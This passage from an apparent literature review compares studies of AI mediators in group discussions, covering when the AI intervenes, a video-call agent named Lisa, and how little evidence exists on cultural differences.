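| *Observe, Ask, Intervene* | Whether the co-host was present | According to speaking time or the clock |
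| Do and colleagues | False alarms or misses, and whether people could object | Every eight minutes |
| Nixon and colleagues | An AI or a third student | Throughout the discussion |
| Muller and colleagues | No AI, one that waited for requests, or one that didn't | On request, or also when it chose to |

If an AI mediator does well, we can't tell whether it chose good moments or just wrote good messages. Hale and Gratch's human mediators differed from the AI in both when they spoke and what they said. To separate the two, researchers could let the AI decide when to speak in one group and have it send the same kind of message at random times in another.

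*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* comes closer to testing timing because it varied how much control people had over an agent, Lisa, in a study of 18 pairs on video calls. In one version, Lisa was a full member of the call, and people had no buttons to control when she joined in, so they had to manage her by saying things like "Hold up, Lisa". In another version, where she was less prominent, pairs often developed their own ideas before inviting her in, so she mostly recombined what they already had. Pairs could also chat socially without her.

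This suggests that an early contribution can shape a discussion in a way that a later one can't. If the AI proposes a testing schedule before Ines and Tom have explained their own, they may spend the meeting discussing the AI's schedule. However, the versions of the agent differed in prominence as well as timing, so the difference in results could have more than one cause.

There is even less evidence about culture. Hale and Gratch recruited people in the United States, Do and colleagues recruited native English speakers there, and Houtti and colleagues recruited students from American institutions. Koala's 18 users came from three countries on three continents, but they all worked for the same company, and Muller and colleagues don't compare the countries. Hale and Gratch warn that a model with a Western perspective could make disputes between people from different cultures worse. A mediator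 told to watch for escalation could easily misjudge a conversation like the one at Tannen's dinner.
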